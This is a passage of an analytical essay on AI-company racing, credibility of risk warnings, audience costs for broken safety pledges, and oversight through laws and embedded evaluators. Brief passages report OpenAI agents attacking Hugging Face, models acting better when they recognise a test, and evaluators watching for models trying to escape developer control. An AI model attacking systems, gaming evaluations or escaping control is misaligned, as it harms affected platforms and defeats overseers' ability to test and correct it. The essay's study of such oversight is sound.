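In Ding's model, B never doubts the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, considers rivals who do. Two companies each have a private system for detecting signs of serious risk. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A warning can look like an attempt to slow a competitor down, so the competitor may suspect the sender of exaggerating the risk.

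The paper finds that companies can fall into a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. In this trap, companies afraid of losing their place in the race set the level of risk at which they would act so high that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. The paper also finds that a company can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing information selectively to make a warning look more severe.

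Even a little suspicion can lead a rival to ignore a true warning. Suppose, as an invented example, that B thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger and will pause only if it becomes at least 50% sure. If B trusts A to warn whenever the danger is real and only then, a warning will make B pause. If B suspects that A would also warn in a fifth of safe cases, a warning raises B's estimate to only 36%, and B carries on. B would ignore a true warning if it expected false alarms in more than one in nine safe cases.

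According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. In the example, suppose B has its own test, which detects 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. A positive result alone would raise B's estimate from 10% to 47%, just short of what it needs. Combined with A's distrusted warning, the result would raise the estimate to 82%, provided errors in the test are unrelated to errors in the warning.

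A system of warnings is difficult to design because rivals need detailed evidence before they will believe a warning, and that evidence may also help them catch up. In Ding's model, it is safer if some warnings never reach rivals.

Anthropic dealt with part of this problem in April. It described a few flaws that developers had already repaired and that others could check. For many of the rest, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details of the flaw. Once a repair was ready, Anthropic could release the details, and anyone could confirm that they matched the code. This protected the software in the meantime, but outsiders could not check most of the evidence when the warning came out. Neowin noted at the time that there was no independent way to verify the company's claims.

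Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a "warning shot", a limited disaster that some people expect to frighten developers into cooperating. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, so the pressure to move first hardly changes when the danger proves greater. A company that trusts itself more than it trusts its rival may even speed up, because it now has more to fear from the rival winning.

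Anthropic made a similar argument about countries in the Mythos announcement, calling the new capabilities "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead". However, OpenAI's training pause in July suggests that an actual incident can slow a company at least briefly.

### The models and the Mythos case

The Mythos announcement differs from the warnings in Ding's model because it included direct evidence of progress. Anthropic published scores for Mythos Preview and its own next-best model on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. It also wrote that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet on a variety of coding tasks. With this evidence, OpenAI did not have to infer from the warning that Anthropic was advanced. Google, another competitor, could use the model itself.

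Anthropic also stood to gain commercially, because the announcement introduced a powerful product to some of the world's largest companies and listed the prices they would pay after the preview. Ding's guarantee for unrewarded warnings therefore doesn't apply. But this doesn't make Altman's description fair, because a company can want both publicity and repairs, and Anthropic gave up sales by keeping the model from most customers and paid for much of the defensive work.

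The repairs are the best evidence that the warning reduced risk. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and were finding them faster than people could verify, disclose and patch them. In Ding's model, defenders act as soon as they hear a warning, so the model probably overstates how quickly a real warning reduces danger. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

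A week after that, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* that the company kept the related Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and defenders had since had two months to prepare. The public release therefore does not prove that the original warning was exaggerated.

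Altman attacked Anthropic's motives, but OpenAI had already accepted that the danger was real, so his reaction only superficially resembles the distrust described in the early-warning paper. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.4 as having "high" cyber capability under its own safety rules and had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week before he spoke. It had similar evidence of its own, which made it the kind of rival that is easiest to convince, according to the paper.

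By autumn, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies looked similar. On October 29, Altman said that "we have known for a while" that models were getting good at finding vulnerabilities (Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). A week later, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers for fear of misuse, according to Shao's (2026) *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Anthropic had introduced three tiers of access for security professionals in October. Each company could have reached this policy from its own test results, uninfluenced by the other's statements. OpenAI was also not among the launch partners that Anthropic named in April, so the similarity is not evidence of the joint action that the early-warning paper describes.

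The warning may have affected OpenAI most through the US government, which neither Ding nor the early-warning paper includes. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that officials had grown increasingly concerned since Anthropic's warning. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Later that month, a federal review held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials might have acted on the models' abilities anyway, but the warning plausibly helped delay a competitor's general release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* allows for this effect because it predicts that warnings matter when they lead regulators to change what companies gain by rushing.

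The government's new interest hurt Anthropic first, since export controls on its models came two weeks before OpenAI limited its release. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Amodei for coming to Washington and saying that "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Other executives may conclude that keeping such findings private is safer. In Ding's example without outside rewards, a company gains at most 0.75 from giving a warning, so an expected penalty of that size would be enough to stop all voluntary warnings.

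## What breaking a public pledge costs

Fear of punishment can make a company keep its promises, though it can also make it stay silent about a danger. The penalty for going back on a public promise is called an audience cost. When this penalty exceeds what a company would gain by breaking its promise, a rival has a reason to believe a promise it would otherwise ignore. Political scientists developed this idea to explain threats of war, so most of the experiments on it concern presidents rather than companies.

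### How a public threat becomes credible

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

*Tying hands* means making a promise or threat credible by arranging to be penalized for breaking it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government would suffer 5 units of harm from fighting and 3 from conceding quietly, so it would rather concede. If it has publicly threatened war and voters would punish a retreat by a further 4 units, conceding now does 7 units of harm, and the government prefers to fight. A government that would suffer 12 units from fighting would still retreat after making the threat, but it would suffer 7 units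 instead of 3. It therefore has a reason not to make the threat unless it is fairly sure the other side will give way. An opponent who hears the threat can infer that the government either was determined to fight all along or has now become so.

Fearon concludes that, once a crisis has begun, the side whose leader could face greater punishment at home for backing down is less likely to do so, whatever the military balance. If the same holds for companies, a promise to be careful is more believable from a company whose staff and investors could punish its chief executive than from Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

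Tying one's hands with a public pledge is dangerous if both sides do it before either knows how determined the other is, because each would then lose too much by backing down. Two AI companies would be in a similar position if each had promised investors that it would be first.

### What audiences punish

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether people punish leaders who make empty threats. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

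Leaders may have little control over the size of the penalty for breaking a public pledge. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* points out that Tomz found a larger penalty for backing down once fighting had begun, but did not find that a show of force beforehand increased it. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders show their resolve by exposing themselves to ever larger penalties. Similarly, an executive who repeats a safety promise more solemnly may not increase the penalty for breaking it.

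A good excuse also reduces the penalty. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz published similar surveys in 2012. In some versions, the president explained that new information had made backing down the wiser course. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) quotes an earlier draft of that study, which found that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis.

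In later experiments, reported in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separate the penalty for going back on a threat from a "belligerence cost", which audiences impose on a leader for threatening force at all. They conclude that the usual experiments may overstate how much people mind inconsistency itself. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* attributes most of the measured penalty to a third cause, the impression that a leader who failed to get the desired result is incompetent.

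*Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if people dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. A pledge to pause AI development is also a promise not to act. But a company that breaks such a pledge and then releases a popular model does not look incompetent to its customers, so it may escape the largest part of the penalty. Investors may dislike the pledge from the start, just as some voters dislike a threat of war whether or not the president carries it out.

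### How rarely the penalty decides a real crisis

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided binding threats and kept the time, place and trigger vague, as in President Eisenhower's doctrine of responding to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Audiences cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched the leader's earlier words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

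Defenders of the theory reply that large audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who face them do not bluff. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes abandon threats, and that historians can see what happens to those leaders afterwards. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the penalty by drawing attention to a broken threat that voters might hardly notice in the news.

The few publics found to have punished a leader for not carrying out a threat had wanted a hard line before the leader made it. By analogy, the people most likely to punish a broken safety pledge are those who wanted the safety work anyway, such as safety researchers inside the company. Most customers probably care more about how well the product works.

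Snyder and Borghard examined only threats, and excluded public commitments made long before a crisis. A company's safety policy resembles the commitments they excluded, so their evidence bears on it only indirectly. Their last objection, that foreign dictators do not understand how democratic publics punish leaders, also applies less to AI companies, which hire each other's staff and sell to the same customers, and so should be able to judge what a rival would lose by breaking its word.

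### How large the penalty must be

Let *q* be the probability that outsiders detect a broken pledge, *K* the penalty if they do, and *g* what the company gains by breaking it. The pledge holds if

*qK* > *g*.

In the two-company stag hunt, a company that has promised to be careful gains 2 by rushing if its rival rushes. If outsiders would detect the broken promise 25% of the time, the penalty needed to deter this must exceed 8, which is twice what each company gets when both are careful.

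The necessary penalty is much smaller if the company thinks its rival will probably be careful. The table covers both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone rusher gets 5.

| Game | Chance that the rival is careful | Gain from breaking the pledge | Penalty needed at 25% detection | Penalty needed at certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0% | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
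| Stag hunt | 100% | −1 | None | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60% | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, a small penalty for breaking a promise is enough to make a company careful if it is already almost confident enough to be. If company B knows the penalty will make company A keep its promise, B does best by being careful too, and A never incurs the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would rush ahead and leave A with nothing if only A were bound by a promise. A company should therefore make a binding promise on its own only if it believes its rivals would rather be careful than win by rushing.

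Penalties that apply to both companies can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where reassuring words can matter again. At 25% detection, a penalty of 6 lowers a rushing company's payoff by 1.5 on average. A company that rushes alone then gets 3.5 instead of 5, and two rushing companies get 0.5 each. Being careful is now the best choice for a company that thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful. At the same detection rate, any penalty between 4 and 8 produces a stag hunt.

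Excuses weaken a pledge most when a company is most tempted to break it. If the penalty for breaking a pledge is 12 and the chance of detection is 25%, the average penalty is 3, which outweighs a gain of 2. But if a rival then rushes, the company can tell its critics that circumstances have changed. If that excuse halves the penalty, the average falls to 1.5, and the company does better by breaking its pledge.

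A company can also withdraw a promise openly instead of breaking it in secret. Everyone then knows, but the company can choose when to announce the withdrawal and explain its reasons. If a secret breach has a 25% chance of being caught, open withdrawal carries the smaller expected penalty only if candour and a good explanation reduce the penalty by more than three-quarters.

### Promised release dates

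Promises of speed create audience costs too. If a chief executive has promised customers a model by June and the safety team asks for six more weeks, the company must either miss the date or cut its testing. Everybody will notice a missed date, but outsiders may never learn that the company cut its testing. If they have a 25% chance of finding out, the penalty for cutting the tests would have to be four times the penalty for missing the date just to make the expected penalties equal.

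The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet its May launch date, and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person familiar with the matter told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It had announced the launch event to the public only a few days beforehand, so most of the pressure probably came from the company's own schedule rather than from a public promise.

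Companies can also miss a date and suffer little for it. On July 11, 2025, Altman postponed a model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week, writing that the company needed time for "additional safety tests". OpenAI released it for download on August 5, and the delay did no obvious lasting damage to the company. Musk has missed many of his own forecasts without losing his investors. Audience costs favour speed when dates are public and tests are not, but a chief executive who gives safety as the reason for a delay may avoid most of them.

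### What companies have paid for broken promises

The best measurements of this cost come from outside AI. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025) covers 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. 88 of them missed their targets, and another 320 stopped reporting on them. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. The researchers found no significant change in share prices, press coverage, environmental ratings or environmental shareholder proposals for the companies that missed their targets. Yet many of these companies had gained better press and ratings when they announced the targets.

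If press coverage were the only way to detect a broken promise, the detection rate based on those figures would be 3.4%, and a penalty would have to exceed about 59 to outweigh a gain of 2. Investors can also read a company's environmental reports, so the true rate was probably higher, but the companies still faced no penalty that the researchers could measure. AI companies attract far more attention, so a broken safety promise by one of them would be more likely to make the news.

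A company would face consequences for breaking a pledge only if the breach came to light. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies had promised to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score on that promise was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so a rival with the same public evidence could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

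OpenAI's promise to its alignment researchers was more specific. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over four years. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

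The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor. These departures are the clearest penalty in the AI industry for a broken safety promise, although Sutskever had other reasons to leave, having voted to dismiss Altman the previous November. Investors were less troubled, and in October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion.

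The promise was also hard to enforce because it was vague about timing. With four years to deliver, OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power near the end. Outsiders could not see how many chips the team was using, and learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked.

Customers can react much faster when they object to what a company does. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to do classified work for the Pentagon, hours after the government had moved to cut off Anthropic. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as they had the day before, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by TechCrunch. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within days, Altman admitted that the agreement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording to restrict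 domestic surveillance.

However, most of these customers seem to have been objecting to the agreement and favoring Anthropic's position, not punishing a broken promise. This fits Snyder and Borghard's finding that audiences care more about policy than consistency. A one-day jump in removals is also weak evidence of how many users left for good. The episode shows that customers can make a company revise a decision within a week if the decision is public and easy to understand, but a shortened safety test does not meet those conditions.

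### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Three days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had abandoned the best-known safety promise in the industry. In September 2023 it had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking what its models could do to the safeguards they required. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. If it could not meet the requirements in time, it promised to stop training more powerful models or to delay releasing them. The policy later included an escape clause that let Anthropic relax some safeguards if a rival moved first.

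On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. TIME broke the story under the headline "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quoted this remark.

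Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, it could not always tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, which left little hope that it would require the same safeguards of everyone. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable states' efforts to steal a model was "currently not possible".

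Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Instead it separated the measures it would take whatever other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a plan of safety work, whose targets it described as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards". According to TIME, Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

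The old promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it began using in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped devise such policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. If so, Anthropic's pledge helped prompt theirs, but it was not the only influence. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and DeepMind did not publish its full framework until May 2024.

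Critics objected both to the new policy and to the broken promise. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that the change showed society was unprepared for the risks. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Others complained that Anthropic's employees had described the policy as binding for years, and that people had joined or supported the company partly for that reason. Anthropic's defenders replied that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. That is true, but it means rivals should never have treated the promise as a firm commitment.

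*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, took a more favourable view. GovAI's researchers thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, which would reduce safety without harming Anthropic itself.

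The decision brought Anthropic critical headlines and lasting complaints from people who care about AI safety, but no major customer or investor is known to have left over it. A few days later, many new users came to Claude because of the company's stand against the Pentagon, and that growth may have hidden any smaller loss. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that by September Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was winning the AI race.

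The experiments on presidents suggest that the penalty would be small, because Anthropic explained that circumstances had changed and acted before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and openly breaking its word. Its competitors' speed was both its reason for abandoning the promise and its excuse. The case cannot show how large the penalty would be for a company that broke a promise in secret and was found out.

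Rivals now also have a reason to discount Anthropic's next promise, though this harm is less visible. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions of the policy by July. Frequent revision can improve a safety policy, but it also makes any one version a poor guide to what the company will do a year later.

### Amodei's defence

The complaint returned in October, after the leak of a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine criticisms of the company, including its enormous purchases of computing power and the bill itself, which would have overridden parts of state law. The fifth was that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

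Amodei replied at length on X on October 21. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the change of policy as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled three of Calvin's other points better, including the bill. He then listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included supporting California's AI safety law, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and adopting strict biological safeguards. The safeguards are so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

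The most striking item was the delay of Mythos. Anthropic first had models of that class in February, the month it dropped its promise to pause, but did not offer them to the general public until June. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Such a lead does not last long; earlier in October, Anthropic had said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

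*Sinking costs* means making an intention credible by accepting a loss now, whatever happens later. A rival can learn more from four months of lost sales than from a promise, because a company with no interest in safety would be unlikely to give up those sales. But Anthropic earned goodwill and prepared future customers during the delay, so its net loss was smaller than the lost sales. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The delay also doesn't penalize Anthropic for behaving differently next time.

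Amodei's general argument gives rivals a clearer idea of how much restraint to expect from Anthropic. He describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, and he says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A company that believes this can accept a delay that uses up part of its lead, but it will be reluctant to accept a pause that lets competitors pass it, which the 2023 promise might have required.

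On November 30, nine months after giving up that promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No earlier pledge required this. The pause Amodei announced applies to general release, while the old promise also covered training, which competitors cannot see.

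## How a pledge is made binding

Competitors cannot see a training run, so they have to judge a promise about one by what the company would lose by breaking it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon compared sinking costs, for example by moving troops, with tying hands through a public commitment. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because those who keep their word lose nothing. But tying hands also raises the risk of war, since it makes it hard for a leader to retreat from a mistake.

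In the two-company stag hunt, sinking costs can overcome Aumann's objection that a company planning to rush would also promise to be careful. Suppose A first gives up 1.5 units in public, say by leaving rented chips idle. If B believes A and both are careful, A ends up with 2.5, more than the 2 it gets when both rush. If A planned to rush, fooling B would gain it only 1 unit (3 instead of 2), less than the 1.5 it gave up. B can therefore infer that A means to be careful. Giving up any amount between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

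A costly gesture can't make a pledge believable in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company that rushes alone gets 5. An honest company would give up at most 2 to be believed, but a company that planned to rush would give up as much as 3, so it could copy any gesture the honest company was willing to make. Penalties that apply to both companies can still work there, so laws and inspections should be more effective than costly gestures when the temptation to rush is strong.

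*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, a research institute at Georgetown University, adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's two. *Installment costs* are costs the sender will pay later, such as those of continuing inspections. *Reducible costs* are costs the sender pays at the start but can partly recover over time. Recent measures by AI companies include examples of all four kinds.

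| Kind of cost | Example | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A safety policy published under California law | A fine of up to $1 million for a breach, but only a published explanation for an open change |
| Sunk | Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | The company cannot get most of the lost time back |
| Installment | Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop better ones | Some bad publicity |
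| Installment | Access for outside evaluators | Bad publicity, and suspicion about what they had found |
| Reducible | Repairing security flaws in a company's own systems | The company would expose its own secrets |

The costs of many safety measures are partly reducible, meaning that later benefits can offset them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. A practice that attracts staff costs less than it seems to, so it is weaker evidence of good intentions. Competitors also have a selfish reason to copy it.

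Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, sat on OpenAI's board when it was published. The report treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot as a costly signal of restraint, and contrasted it with the rush that followed ChatGPT. Altman complained to Toner that the report damaged OpenAI, according to a New York Times article published in November 2023, after the board had dismissed him. He evidently cared how outsiders compared the two companies' signals.

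### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. Each company chooses its own rules. If it materially changes the policy, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

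A $1 million fine is very little for these companies. The duty to publish a policy applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If outsiders detected a quarter of violations, the expected fine would offset a gain of only $250,000. A public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, particularly if it forced the company to hand over internal documents.

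New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety policies and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not take effect until January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety policy, share it with the EU's AI Office and assess their most advanced models against it. The code has no fines, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The European Commission gained the power to impose these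 fines in August 2026. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, can try to show compliance in another way.

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the policy required special safeguards to keep a model at that level from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

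OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who later criticised Anthropic too, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public record of a fine.

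In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI had published another policy in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and Europe. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and pointed to its assessments under the older policy. The Midas Project objected that the older policy does not cover loss of control.

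California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. The title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition carries a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations and order a company to change its conduct. Such an order could bind OpenAI more tightly than a $1 million fine. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

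SB 53 makes it easy for rivals to see when a company openly changes its policy, but the two complaints suggest that a company has little to fear from a disputed breach. The law may also encourage companies to be vague, since the state can enforce a precise rule, but a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can nearly always say that it provided them.

OpenAI has also accepted restrictions by agreement. It needed the consent of California and Delaware to reorganise its business in October 2025, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists a promise to prioritise safety among the concessions the state obtained. A safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt the release of a model. OpenAI could not drop this arrangement by rewriting a web page, but the arrangement depends on the committee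 using its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the non-profit is not exercising enough oversight.

### What shareholders can punish

Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). American law already forbade the company to defraud private investors. But a listed company has many more shareholders, who can sue together if they bought at a price inflated by a false statement. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misstated an important fact and that this caused them a loss.

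Shareholders can challenge a false statement about the past in court much more easily than a broken promise. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague assurances, such as that safety is a priority, and federal law protects many forecasts that carry suitable warnings. Shareholders would therefore have a stronger case over "We delayed the pretraining of our next model", if it were untrue, than over "We expect that we would slow down".

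Even then, shareholders might have no loss to recover. If they learned that Anthropic had secretly kept to its original schedule, they might worry about its honesty but be pleased that its next model would arrive sooner, and the share price might rise. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case without proving that investors lost money. Still, securities law probably deters false claims about completed safety tests better than false claims about going slowly, because skipping a test can lead to an accident that destroys the company's value.

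### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can make a secret breach easier to detect, but until recently they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company uses and monitors a model internally, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

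In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models in training, follow decisions about building and using them, and talk to staff. They could therefore check when a training run began, how long a test lasted, and whether the company's monitoring covered all its models. These are the facts a rival most needs and cannot see for itself. Evaluators would find it harder to prove that something did not happen, such as a secret training run on undisclosed computers.

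Anthropic gave a team from METR this kind of access in October. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Most of that spending is in the future, and either company could still avoid it.

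*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor, to whom Amodei compared the evaluators. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR can help rivals without the power to stop a training run, because they mainly need to know whether Anthropic is telling the truth. Rivals would also draw their own conclusions if Anthropic expelled the team.

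The same openness can alarm competitors. In November METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its successors without human help. In Ding's model, such news can lead a rival to speed up. Evaluators could reduce the risk by confirming that a company has kept its promises without publishing how capable its models are, though some of their findings will inevitably be about capability.

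OpenAI has made less progress. On September 12, Altman promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, and on November 16 the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to escape their developers' control. Staff from Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests. METR will examine the company's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

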